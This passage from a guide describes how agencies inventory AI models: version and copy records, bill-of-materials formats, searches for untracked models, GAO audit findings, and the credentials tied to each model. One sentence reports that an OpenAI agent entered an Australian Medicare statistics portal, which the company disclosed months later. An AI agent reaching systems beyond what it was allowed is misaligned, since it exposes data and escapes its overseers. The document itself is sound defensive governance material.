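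The last fields are the status (proposed, in testing, in use, suspended or retired) and the date by which the agency must dispose of the copies or decide to keep them. A model with no end date tends to stay, because nobody has a particular reason to remove it.

### What bills of materials can supply

A supplier can deliver much of the version record as a bill of materials in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, so an agency doesn't have to type the whole entry in by hand. Developers created both formats for ordinary software and have since added fields for AI.

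*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group with more than 90 participants extended SPDX. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, on topics such as the type of model, its training, its known limitations and the origins of its data. Only five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, includes these additions, as does a draft of ISO's next international standard.

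SPDX is unusually strict about licences. Under the rules on SPDX's *AI* page, a conforming entry must give each model exactly one "declared" licence, which is the one the supplier claims, and exactly one "concluded" licence, which is the one that whoever prepared the bill of materials believes applies. Recording both is a good idea for models with published weights, because the licence on a download page may grant rights the developer didn't have. The format is less strict about training. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field takes free text, so a person can read about any fine-tuning, but software can't easily search the description.

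SPDX 3.0 lacks the half of the entry that concerns the agency, which is how the model is configured and deployed. Before the format's release, the researchers asked ten practitioners from outside the working group what they wanted to know about AI systems, without showing them the proposed fields. SPDX covered everything they asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group put off until version 3.1 because they were hard to capture. An agency adding those fields today would be doing so before the experts have agreed on a form for them.

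CycloneDX has a neater way to record which models a version came from. Its *AI Models and Model Cards* has a separate "ancestors" field for them, along with fields for datasets, intended users, performance and limitations. Ecma (2025), an international standards body, adopted version 1.7 of the format in December 2025.

The published CycloneDX example describes a fictional text-to-speech model, version 2.0, derived from base-phoneme-model, version 0.9.0. It lists an error rate of 3.2% of words in general English, with an uncertainty range of 3.0% to 3.5%, which is more informative than a score alone. But it contains no hash for either model, although the format has room for one, and it gives the training data's version only as "SNAPSHOT". Although the record follows the format, an investigator could not tell from it exactly which files the developer used.

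The G7 list is a fair guide to what an agency could ask suppliers for. It has 13 elements for each model, including the producer, version, hash, licence and descent. The G7 members can't require anyone to use it, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). An agency should also ask for the ordinary software bill of materials, which the G7 elements supplement. The current US version is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued in July 2026 with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners.

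### National registries and bank inventories

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, September 2024) proposed that governments keep national registries of the most powerful models. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public or face a fine set as a percentage of the developer's turnover. The registry would cover any model that passed one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ calculations during training. For models trained mainly on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, that threshold would be a thousand times lower.

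The developer would report its legal identity and an emergency contact, the model's size and general design, the computing power and data used in training, the results of any tests and the measures that protect the model. It would also give each version a unique name and a status, such as on the market or recalled. Many of these fields are also in the version record, but the proposal does not ask for a list of copies. It is meant to help a government understand what developers are building, and a developer could answer every question without revealing where its customers keep the weights.

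The rule on versions would also suit an agency badly. To spare developers paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would group similar models into families and require a full new submission only for a version that clearly surpasses the rest, for instance by being 20% larger. Other new versions would need little more than a name. This is reasonable for a regulator watching for dangerous new abilities. But the invented agency's new version is no larger than the original, so it would need little more than a name, and the registry would not show that it was fine-tuned on faulty supply records.

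A better comparison in the same proposal is the Federal Select Agent program, which tracks American organisations that handle certain regulated substances. Each organisation must report which substances it handles, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure, and inspectors confirm the answers. A model inventory needs the same kind of information, because model weights, like dangerous substances, are a risk wherever somebody holds them.

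The registry proposal has no legal force. When the proposal appeared, the nearest US equivalent was a 2023 order by President Biden requiring developers to notify the government of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Banks are the other obvious precedent, because they have kept inventories of their statistical models for years. But US regulators' current expectations of them are fairly weak. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the guidance in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes keeping comprehensive information on models in development or in use as common industry practice. It says a good inventory has enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together, but it does not list the fields an entry should have.

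The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It would cover a bank's formula for predicting loan defaults, for example, but not its chatbot. The banks are therefore not proof that regulators already require inventories of large language models.

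Some of the regulators' reasoning is still useful. They point out that several models can fail together if they rely on the same data or assumptions. The invented agency has six deployments that descend from one supplier's model, so a flaw in the original could affect all six. A search on the descent field would reveal the shared origin, but six separate approvals might not. The regulators also accept that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has finished checking it. In that case, they say, the bank should tell users about the model's limits and consider restricting its use. A military unit could be in the same position, and the honest entry in the test field would then be "not yet tested".

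The table compares the agency's fields with the G7 list and the registry proposal.

| Field in the agency's entry | G7 list | Registry proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, name and version | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the weights | Yes | No |
| Descent | Yes, as part of a general description | Model family and training data |
| Location of each copy | No | No |
| Enclave and classification | Only the sensitivity of datasets | No |
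| Purpose, users and forbidden uses | Intended uses and known weaknesses | The model's functions |
| Accountable owner in the agency | No, only the producer | No, only the developer |
| Authorization to operate | No | No |
| Test results | Yes, mainly on security | Yes |
| Contract and licence | Licence | Whether the model is open |
| Products that contain the model | Components of each system | No |
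| Pointer to credentials | No | No |
| Status and disposal date | No | Status only |

Neither has the fields an agency would need to find a copy, call the person in charge of it and get it deleted. A supplier couldn't fill them in, because only the agency knows the answers.

### A complete entry

The entry below is for the fine-tuned version in the invented agency's secret enclave. All the details are made up, including the supplier, Fernhill. The hashes are shortened here, but a real record would hold all 64 characters. The last column marks a minimum set of fields.

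| Record | Field | Entry | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Supplier and model | Fernhill, Fern 3 | Yes |
| Version | Version label | Fern 3.1, agency spare-parts version 1 | Yes |
| Version | Hash of the weights | SHA-256, 7c41e09b… | Yes |
| Version | Signature | Agency's key, 4 May 2026 | |
| Version | Base version and compression | Fern 3.1, hash 52d8a6f0…; no compression | Yes |
| Version | Fine-tuning data | Unclassified supply records, 2021 to 2025, hash e19b730c… | Yes |
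| Version | Contract and licence | Ends 30 September 2027; fine-tuning allowed; agency must delete all versions within 60 days of the end | |
| Deployment | Enclave and classification | Secret logistics network; inputs up to secret; weights unclassified | Yes |
| Deployment | Purpose | Answers questions about spare parts | Yes |
| Deployment | Users | 340 supply and maintenance staff | |
| Deployment | Forbidden uses | Ordering parts; judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly (both agency rules) | |
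| Deployment | Accountable owner | Head of the spare-parts branch, with name, deputy and telephone number | Yes |
| Deployment | Authorization to operate | System 0417; signing official's name; covers this version; expires 31 March 2027 | Yes |
| Deployment | Tests | 11 May 2026, unclassified enclave, hash 7c41e09b…: 460 of 500 questions correct | |
| Deployment | Products that contain the model | None; staff use the agency's own web page | Yes |
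| Deployment | Credentials | See credential record SP-02 | Yes |
| Deployment | Links to other lists | Information system 0417; no use-case number | |
| Deployment | Status and disposal | In use since 1 June 2026; delete by 29 November 2027 | Yes |
| Copies | Location | 1: server A, Building 3. 2: server B, Building 3. 3: encrypted backup, Building 9 | Yes |
| Copies | Custodian | 1 and 2: server team. 3: backup team | |
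| Copies | Last hash check | 1 and 2: matched on 1 October 2026. 3: matched on 1 June 2026, before encryption | |

A new official could learn a lot from this entry in a few minutes. The authorization expires six months before the contract, so unless somebody renews it, the agency will be paying for a model it isn't allowed to run. Nobody has checked the backup since June, and the backup team can't verify it by comparing the encrypted file with the hash of the weights. They would have to decrypt the file first, or keep a second hash of the encrypted file.

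The model answered 92% of the 500 test questions correctly, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. The test took place in the unclassified enclave, but the hash is the same, so the agency tested exactly the weights it now runs on the secret network. It did not test the document library or settings there, which could be different. Before relying on the 92%, the owner should at least rerun some of the questions on the secret network.

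### The minimum set and the cost of upkeep

The full entry has seven fields for each version, eleven for each deployment and three for each copy. The invented agency has 2 versions, 6 deployments and 18 copies, so it has (2 × 7) + (6 × 11) + (18 × 3) = 134 facts to keep up to date. With a separate, complete entry for each copy, it would have 18 × 21 = 378. The minimum set has five fields for each version, seven for each deployment and one for each copy, which reduces the 134 facts to 70. Linking the records therefore saves more work than dropping fields does.

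The minimum entry lets staff find a model, reach the person in charge and switch it off. Judging whether the model should be running at all also requires the test results, the forbidden uses and the contract terms. An agency starting with nothing should probably fill in the minimum for every model before completing the full entry for any of them, because an unknown model on a secret network is a bigger problem than a missing user count for a known one.

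Some facts are also much harder to recover later. The agency can look up a contract next year, but if the engineer who fine-tuned the model leaves without recording which data they used, nobody may ever be able to find out. The minimum therefore includes descent, even though officials will seldom look at it.

The compulsory part is best kept short. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that practitioners resisted early drafts meant to capture everything, because most organisations don't keep such detailed information. They also cite research showing that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing website, lack a complete *model card*, the standard description of a model. An engineer at a start-up told them that his company usually put off documentation and that he then spent a lot of time explaining things in person. A military office under pressure to deploy quickly would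 probably do much the same.

Software can fill in part of an entry. In a trial at a large multinational software company, web scraping and online services filled in 40% of the SPDX fields for other companies' models. An agency would probably do worse for models in closed enclaves, which can't reach those services, but software inside an enclave can still recompute hashes and list files. People still have to supply the purpose, the forbidden uses and the owner's name, and these are the fields most likely to go out of date without anyone noticing.

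McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They think quarterly updates would be a constant burden and yearly ones would leave the registry out of date. Twice a year also seems reasonable for an agency's routine checks, in addition to corrections whenever something changes. If each check took an hour, the invented agency would spend 12 hours a year on its six deployments. An agency with 500 deployments would spend 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. That is modest compared with the work of searching every server after a theft, but the agency has to budget for the time, or owners will confirm their old entries without looking.

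## Finding the models already on the network

An agency setting up an inventory has to begin with the models it already has, some of which have never had an entry. A model is *untracked* if it is present or in use on a network without a current entry. Models usually become untracked through ordinary work, so the people using one may not know that anyone is looking for it.

### How models become untracked

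Unregistered models often start as local trials. A team tries a model for a few weeks, finds it useful and keeps it without registering it. Staff may then rely on a model that no one has tested for the job, or give it material it has no approval to handle. In November 2022 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began work on an AI tool to identify users of its systems who might be insider threats. The tool did not appear in the agency's AI inventory until June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS is a civilian agency, but little comparable detail is public about searches on classified networks.

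Unregistered work can also waste money. Two IRS units each had an AI tool for analysing the same tax form, and officials responsible for the newer one told GAO that they might have saved time and resources if they had known about the older one sooner.

Downloads are harder to trace than trials. Anyone with an internet connection can download a model with published weights and copy it to other machines under any file name. Some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs when somebody opens the file, so a malicious download could give an outsider control of the computer. Even a harmless model becomes a problem if its developer later finds a fault, because the developer may not know who has copies and needs warning.

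A software update can add a model to a product that an agency approved years ago. Some IRS officials can have Microsoft Teams summarise their meetings with AI, and a feature like this can easily arrive in a routine update. What people say in a meeting may then go to a server that the original approval didn't cover. In a closed enclave, the feature would usually fail because it couldn't reach the supplier, unless the update included the model's weights.

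An agency may not know that a contractor's product contains AI. For example, the IRS uses a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. In 2025 GAO reported that the AI in this service was missing from the IRS inventory. Officials responsible for the contract said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. When an agency doesn't know about a model, nobody there checks how well it works, or knows to remove it if somebody finds a serious flaw.

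A thief can use a forgotten test copy of a model as well as any other copy, and because nobody is watching it, the theft could go unnoticed for months. Keeping an old copy may also breach a contract that required the agency to delete it. An administrator looking for a model to install could also start it up again without knowing why the agency stopped using it.

### Asking the units

The easiest way to find models is to ask every unit what it has. Agencies call this a data call. It can find models that no technical search would, such as one on a laptop in a locked cabinet, and it is the only method that also collects each model's purpose and the name of someone responsible for it. But it depends on people recognising that the question applies to them.

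The IRS inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. Most of the 126 were new, but GAO found that 43 had started before the first inventory and did not appear on the internal list until 2023 or later. If all 43 belonged on the first list, it captured only 10 of 53 uses, or fewer than one in five. That share probably understates how complete the list was, since the rules on what to include changed over the period and the 2022 list was for public reporting. Even so, the first data call clearly missed many uses.

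Officials responsible for some of the missing entries told the auditors that they knew about the inventory but didn't know it covered AI they got through contractors. The agency's requests and presentations hadn't mentioned contracted AI. A unit is more likely to give a useful answer when asked about specific things, such as chatbots, translation tools, downloaded models and finished trials, than when asked whether it "uses AI".

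Secrecy can also keep models off the list. The IRS's criminal investigators had several AI tools for gathering online information, and none was in the inventory. The investigators said the rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that listing the tools might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested describing sensitive uses briefly in the main inventory and keeping a separate, more detailed list of them. Intelligence agencies could do the same for each compartment (a body of secret material that only named people may see).

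A unit that reports no AI may not have looked. The Small Business Administration told GAO that it had no AI uses in the 2022 round of inventories. In 2024 a senator asked the agency why it hadn't reported some uses even though it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published its first inventory, with seven uses, in March 2026.

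Agencies also have to decide whether to accept incomplete answers. After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because its officials preferred a partial entry to none. GAO found that 62 entries each had at least one fault, and it wanted stronger checks. Accepting partial entries is reasonable in a first search, because a name and a contact are enough for somebody to follow up. But each partial entry needs a completion deadline, because without one it is likely to stay incomplete.

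### Reading contracts and bills of materials

Contracts can reveal models that units don't know about. Staff search the agency's contracts for words that suggest AI, read the matching contracts and ask each supplier which models its product uses. Defence contractors had a similar job in 2026, when they searched their own systems for Anthropic's products.

Keyword searches for AI miss contracts that never mention it. IRS procurement officials told GAO that a contract usually describes the result the agency wants, not the technology that produces it. An official who had tested keyword searches nevertheless thought they were feasible. The testers had used terms from OMB's guidance without asking the IRS's own AI team to suggest others or help review the results. Searching for "transcription", "biometric" or the names of well-known models would probably find products that a search for "artificial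 intelligence" would miss.

In May 2025 the IRS had no plans to review its existing contracts, although it already owned software that could search their full text. One official said there were thousands of contracting documents still to examine. The auditors recommended that the IRS identify all its contracts involving AI. It agreed to this and their seven other recommendations in March 2026.

A bill of materials is easier to search because it lists a product's models as components. But older contracts may not require one, and a bill that was correct on delivery can be wrong after the next update. An agency can ask for a current bill when it renews the contract and require a new one whenever the supplier changes a model.

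Contracts and bills of materials do not help an agency find free downloads, or outside systems that its employees use but it did not buy. In 2021 GAO reported that 20 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used systems with facial recognition. Some of the systems belonged to states, local governments or private organisations, and most of the agencies did not track which of these their employees used. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking them, and ten had set up a way to do so by November 2023.

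### Scanning storage for weights

A storage scan is a search of an agency's disks for files that contain model weights. It can find a model even if everyone who installed it has left. A thorough scan has five steps:

1. The software lists every file above a certain size, such as 100 megabytes.
2. It reads the first few bytes of each file to identify the format. A file in the common GGUF format begins with those four letters, so changing the file's name doesn't conceal it.
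3. Where the format allows, it reads the file's header, a short description of how the weights are arranged.
4. It computes the hash of each weight file and compares it with the hashes in the inventory.
5. Staff trace the owner of every file that doesn't match.

The header helps staff find fine-tuned versions, which a search by hash alone would miss. Fine-tuning changes the numbers but usually not their arrangement. If the invented agency scanned for the arrangement of Fernhill's original model, it could find copies of both versions and then use the hashes to tell them apart. A matching arrangement doesn't prove that one model was derived from another, because unrelated models can share a design, but staff can use it to decide which files to examine first.

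Reading the headers first also saves time. A server that hashes half a gigabyte a second would take about 2.3 days to hash 100 terabytes of files. The scan can skip most of that work by hashing only the files that look like weights.

The scan can miss small models because they fall below the size limit. Some fine-tuning methods also save their changes in a separate, much smaller file, which is useless without the original weights but turns them into a different version. A lower limit catches more of these files but gives staff more false alarms to clear. Encrypted backups are even harder to identify because the software can't read the format or the header. The scan also won't find anything on a disk that is switched off or disconnected, which is where forgotten test copies often are.

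In a closed enclave, a scan is probably the best way to find stored copies, but the account that runs it needs permission to read nearly every file, so anyone who took over that account could read them too. In a top secret enclave with many compartments, it would be safer for each compartment's administrators to run the scan and send only the hashes and file locations to the inventory team.

A scan can't find a model that the agency uses as a hosted service, because the weights are on the supplier's machines.

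### Watching network traffic and accelerators

On an unclassified network, the agency's internet gateway normally records which outside computers staff connect to. A connection to an AI company's servers suggests that somebody is using the company's models, even if encryption hides the questions and answers. The same records can show large downloads from model-sharing websites.

Checking traffic records works less well when a model is inside another product. The employee's computer connects to the product company, whose servers pass the question to the model, so the agency sees only the company's familiar network address. Traffic records also miss anything that staff do on their own phones.

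A closed enclave has no connections to AI companies on the internet. Files from outside should normally enter through a controlled transfer point, where staff inspect and log them, so old transfer logs are a good place to look for large weight files. Within the enclave, copying a 140-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about 19 minutes, long enough to stand out in traffic records if ordinary transfers are small. Another clue is an unlisted server that receives short messages from dozens of desks. Neither traffic pattern would reveal a model that somebody trained and used on a single machine.

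Large models usually run on *accelerators*, processors designed for the kind of calculation AI needs. Monitoring software can show which program is using each accelerator and how much of the accelerator's memory is full. A 140-gigabyte model would need at least two accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The memory typically stays full between questions, while processor use jumps whenever someone asks one. Weather forecasts and engineering simulations also use accelerators heavily, so staff have to check what each program is before counting it as a model.

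Accelerator records miss model copies that nobody is running and compressed models small enough to run on a laptop's ordinary processor. If an agency rents accelerators from a cloud company, the bill may be an easier place to start, since a unit that pays for them every month should be able to explain what it runs on them.

### Reading access logs

Software that makes a model available to many users can usually record the time, account and model name for each request. These logs show which models people use, including those that come with a subscription but are not named in any contract. The logs can also reveal outdated entries. If the inventory lists a deployment as in use but the logs show no requests for six months, the entry is probably out of date.

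An access log may identify a model only by a nickname, such as "default model", which can refer to a different version after an administrator changes the settings. If several people share an account, the log won't show which of them asked each question. Use of a model that an analyst runs on a workstation may not be logged.

For a hosted service, the supplier or its cloud company may hold the logs, so an agency that wants them should ask for them in the contract.

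Even a complete inventory of an agency's own models would not reveal outside agents. For example, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Australian Medicare statistics in June 2026, but the company did not tell the government until September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The table compares the methods in the two places where models are hardest to find.

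| Method | Closed enclave | Supplier-hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Asking units | Works if the unit can answer on the same network | Finds known services, but staff may not know the model |
| Contracts and bills of materials | Show purchased products, often without naming the enclave | Usually the best starting point |
| Storage scan | Finds readable weight files on connected disks | Finds nothing |
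| Network traffic | Shows internal transfers and busy servers | Shows direct connections, but not a model behind another product |
| Accelerator use | Finds large models while they are running | Finds nothing |
| Access logs | Show use of shared models, if logging is on | Depend on what the supplier provides |

An agency with limited staff could begin with a data call and a contract search across the whole agency, then scan storage in its most sensitive enclaves. This would miss some models, particularly those downloaded to unclassified laptops, but it would cover hosted services and the weights that a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal.

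### The Pentagon's first AI inventory

The Pentagon's first attempt at a full list of its AI activities relied mainly on budget records. Congress had asked for the list because it was concerned that these activities were poorly coordinated. In April 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, reported 685 projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2022) gives the breakdown.

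| Part of the department | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Others | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The inventory left out all classified projects and everything the department paid for from its operations and maintenance budget. The center said software couldn't yet read the budget documents for either. This made the work manageable but excluded the secret networks where an inventory matters most. It probably also excluded many tools already in daily use, since operations and maintenance money pays for much of the department's routine activity. The center expected to find more projects but could not estimate how many.

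The figure of 685 is the number of budget accounts that include AI activities, so it doesn't show how many models the department had. One account could fund several models, or research that never produced one. Budget records also don't separate out AI that is part of a larger system. The department didn't require its organisations to report separately on information technology embedded in weapon systems, because that technology was hard to identify in the budget.

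GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022), a separate review, examined how the department had compiled the list. The auditors read the center's report and plans, interviewed officials and compared the work with federal standards for reliable information. They also sent a survey to 61 people in 39 defence organisations, mainly about how they worked together on AI, and 54 replied. The auditors found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent way to identify or track it. Two organisations with the same software would therefore have reported different totals if only one counted a statistical forecasting program as AI.

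The auditors didn't search any networks themselves, so their review shows how the list came to be incomplete but not what was missing. The Pentagon agreed to all seven of their recommendations, including one for a high-level plan or roadmap for preparing the inventory.

GAO now lists six of the seven recommendations as implemented. It closed the inventory recommendation after the Pentagon gave OMB a roadmap with activities and completion dates. That roadmap was all the recommendation required, so the closure does not show that the department completed the inventory. The Pentagon also issued a common vocabulary for AI in September 2023. The recommendation still open is for guidance on which parts of the department are responsible for what when they work together on AI. As of August 2025, the department had not published the directive meant to define those responsibilities.

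### Errors in the civilian inventories

Civilian agencies had trouble even with unclassified inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) checked the 2022 inventories of 23 agencies against the government's instructions. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current and planned uses, of which 888 were public. Only five of the twenty provided complete information for every use.

The inventories lacked some information and included entries that didn't belong. GAO found that 346 entries gave no stage of development and another 151 gave an answer that wasn't one of the options, such as "FDA approved" from the Department of Veterans Affairs. These entries made up 40% of the list, so nobody could tell from the inventories how much of the government's AI was in use. Nine agencies had included 277 research projects despite instructions to leave them out, and the State Department later removed 15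 entries because they weren't AI. Four agencies had listed some uses twice.

Agencies blamed the errors on staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions, among other things. The form itself caused some of them. Veterans Affairs officials said that none of the choices fitted their projects and that there was no box for "other". An agency designing its own data call could avoid some of these errors by testing the form on two or three units first.

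These errors make 1,241 a poor measure of how much AI the agencies had, because the count included surplus entries and omitted unreported uses. The auditors could find surplus entries by reading the list the agencies had submitted, but they had no comparable way to find missing ones because they did not search the agencies' systems.

GAO still lists at least 12 of its 15 recommendations for correcting these inventories as open, but its notes on them date from 2024, and some agencies may have acted since. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had each submitted a newer inventory by then, and GAO found that both inventories still had gaps.

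### Estimating what the searches missed

An agency can roughly estimate how many models it has not found by comparing the results of two independent searches. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a large agency wants to know how many models it runs on its own machines. It surveys its units, which declare 120 deployments. A separate team scans storage for weight files, traces them to the models in use and finds 80 deployments. Of these, 60 are on both lists, so the agency knows of 120 + 80 − 60 = 140 deployments.

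The scan provides a test of the survey. Of the 80 deployments that the scan found, the survey had also found 60, or 75%. If the survey caught 75% of all deployments, and that came to 120, there must be 120 ÷ 0.75 = 160 in total. The general formula is:

total ≈ (found by the survey × found by the scan) ÷ found by both = (120 × 80) ÷ 60 = 160

About 20 deployments would then still be missing, though chance alone could put the number between about 6 and 34.

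The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the scan is equally likely to find a deployment whether or not the survey found it. This is seldom quite true, because a well-run project is likely to have both a manager who answers surveys and a server that scanners can reach, while a forgotten trial may have neither.

The next table shows how badly this can mislead. In this version of the example, the agency actually has 240 deployments, and both searches find a much larger share of the well-documented ones than of the rest.

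| | Well documented | Poorly documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deployments | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Found by the survey | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Found by the scan | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Found by both | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The agency would see the same three figures as before, 120, 80 and 60, and again estimate a total of 160. It would think that 20 deployments were missing when 100 were. Nearly all of the missing deployments would be poorly documented, and so more likely to lack an owner or an approval.

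Estimating each group separately gives the right answer here, with (72 × 60) ÷ 54 = 80 for the well-documented deployments and (48 × 20) ÷ 6 = 160 for the others. A real agency would have to guess which differences between deployments matter, and an estimate based on only six matches would be very rough. Separate estimates also miss deployments that neither search could find, such as an undeclared model on a laptop that no scanner reaches.

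The way staff carry out the searches can also make one search depend on the other. If the scanning team uses the survey answers to choose which servers to scan, it will find many of the same deployments, and the estimate will be too low. If it avoids units that answered the survey, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With 30 deployments in common instead of 60, the formula would give 320. The scanning team should therefore not see the survey results until it has finished.

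Staff also need to recognise when two records describe the same deployment. If they missed ten of the 60 matches because the survey used product names and the scan used file names, the estimate would rise from 160 to 192. Both searches should use the same definition of a deployment and take place within a few weeks of each other, before many models are added or removed.

Every kind of search tends to miss badly documented models, so an agency should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. Auditors can check it further by sampling. The agency can also learn from deployments that only one search found. In the example, the scan found 20 that no unit had declared, and asking the units responsible why they hadn't declared them would help the agency write a better survey.

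## Tying each model to its credentials

The credentials for the invented agency's spare-parts assistant have a separate record, SP-02. They may be passwords, certificates, keys or tokens. SP-02 describes each one and names its holder, but the passwords and keys themselves stay in a secure store.

Agencies already keep lists of accounts, usually sorted by person or machine. Such a list can show that an account called "svc-parts-2" exists without showing which model it serves. If the agency retires the model, staff may not realise that they should close the account too.

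### Three kinds of access

*Query access* lets a person or program send questions to a model. *Weight access* lets someone read, copy or change the file of weights. *Tool access* lets the model, or an agent built on it, reach documents, databases and other programs.

A thief with a query credential can use the model until the agency notices and cancels the credential. Losing a weight credential is worse, because the thief can copy the weight file and keep it after the credential is cancelled. A thief with a tool credential may be able to open the database directly, without using the model.

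Access to a model's weights is the hardest kind to list, because the people who have it often hold accounts that don't mention the model, such as a storage administrator's account that can read every file on a server. For a hosted service, the agency can't see the accounts of the supplier's or cloud host's staff, but it can use the contract to find out how many people have access and how quickly the supplier removes access for those who leave. In a closed enclave, a supplier's technician may get a temporary account to install or repair the model, and the record should include the date that account expires.

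This is what SP-02 might contain for the assistant on the secret network.

| Credential | Access | Holder | What it allows | Next review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the "parts users" group | Query | 340 supply and maintenance staff | Asking questions through the web page | 1 December 2026 |
| Web page certificate | Query | The agency's web server | Passing questions to the model | 30 November 2026 |
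| Administrator accounts | Weight | Four people in the server team | Reading and replacing files on servers A and B | 1 December 2026 |
| Backup decryption key | Weight | Two people in the backup team | Restoring the copy in Building 9 | 1 December 2026 |
| Library account | Tool | The assistant | Reading parts manuals, but not changing them | 30 November 2026 |

The record lists the user group once instead of 340 identity cards, because each card belongs to a person and opens many other systems. It also shows that only six people can reach the weights. If a copy of the weights turned up somewhere it shouldn't, investigators would probably start with those six accounts.

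### Certificates, keys and tokens

The web server and the assistant each have a *non-person identity*, an account that belongs to software or a device. Software can't put a card in a reader and type a PIN, so it needs another way to prove what it is.

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a program sends when it connects to a service through an application programming interface (API). NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US government's standards agency, warns that an API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it. API keys also tend to give access to a whole service instead of one part of it, and people often leave them in readable form in settings files and logs.

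A certificate is safer. The web server would get one and use it like this:

1. The server creates a private and a public key, like those a supplier uses to sign weights.
2. The agency's certificate authority, the system that vouches for identities, checks the request. It then signs a short file containing the server's name, its public key and an expiry date. This file is the certificate.
3. When the server connects to the model, the model's software sends it a new random number.
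4. The server signs the number with its private key, and the model's software uses the certificate to check the signature.

The private key never crosses the network, so someone who records the exchange can't reuse it. A thief could still copy the key from the server's disk, which is why many organisations keep private keys in a chip that won't export them.

A program proves its identity to an authorization server, which gives it a token, a signed pass stating what the program may do and until when. With most tokens, anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. A newer method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key, so a thief would need both.

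The key that signs tokens needs the strongest protection. Foreign attackers once used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens and read US government email, taking more than 60,000 messages from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). A forged token would not appear on the agency's list of issued tokens, so the credential record should include the signing keys as well as the accounts that depend on them.

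### From request to revocation

Suppose the spare-parts branch wants its assistant to look up stock levels in a database on the secret network. The assistant would then be an agent, because it would take actions through a software tool. Its new credential would go through eight steps:

1. *Request.* The head of the branch asks for access to the database and says what it is for and how long the branch needs it.
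2. *Approval.* The official responsible for the database decides. The branch head answers for the assistant but not for the stock data.
3. *Binding.* The identity team creates the account and attaches the number of the assistant's inventory entry to it.
4. *Scope.* The team limits the account to reading part numbers and quantities.
5. *Validity.* The account gets a certificate that lasts 90 days, which it uses to obtain tokens that last an hour.
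6. *Renewal.* Software renews the tokens automatically. It renews the certificate only if the inventory entry is still current and the branch head confirms the need.
7. *Logging.* The database records each request, the agent that made it and the person it was acting for.
8. *Revocation.* When the use ends, or if somebody suspects theft, the team disables the account and cancels the certificate and any live tokens.

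The entry forbids the assistant to order parts. Until now that was only a written rule, but a read-only database account enforces it, because the assistant can't use that account to place an order there, whatever a user asks for.

Credentials that expire quickly do less damage if stolen. If a thief is equally likely to steal a key at any point in its life, a one-year key has six months left on average when stolen, and a one-hour token has 30 minutes. But a system stops working if it can't renew its credentials on time. A ship that loses contact with its certificate authority for a month would need longer-lasting certificates, or an authority on board.

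Automatic renewal can undo the benefit of short-lived tokens. If the renewal software never checks whether the model's inventory entry is current, an agent left running after the model is retired could keep collecting one-hour tokens for years.

Revocation can also take longer than it seems. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date but don't check with the issuer that it is still valid. Disabling the account then stops new tokens from being issued, but an existing one works for up to another hour. For certificates, services usually check a list of revoked ones, which may be days old in a closed enclave if somebody has to carry it in. The identity team can test for these delays by trying the old credential after revoking it.

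### Two exposed xAI keys

On 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a private xAI key in a script called "agent.py" on the code-sharing website GitHub. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that he did so by accident. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys said the key gave access to at least 52 of xAI's language models, the newest created four days before the leak.

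The script disappeared from GitHub shortly after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article on 14 July, so it was usable for at least about a day. xAI does not appear to have said when it revoked the key.

The key let anyone query the models. Nothing in the reporting indicates that it also gave access to their weights or to the government databases Elez could use in his job. xAI announced on 14 July that the Pentagon would start using its Grok models under a contract worth up to $200 million, but no evidence connects the key to a Pentagon system.

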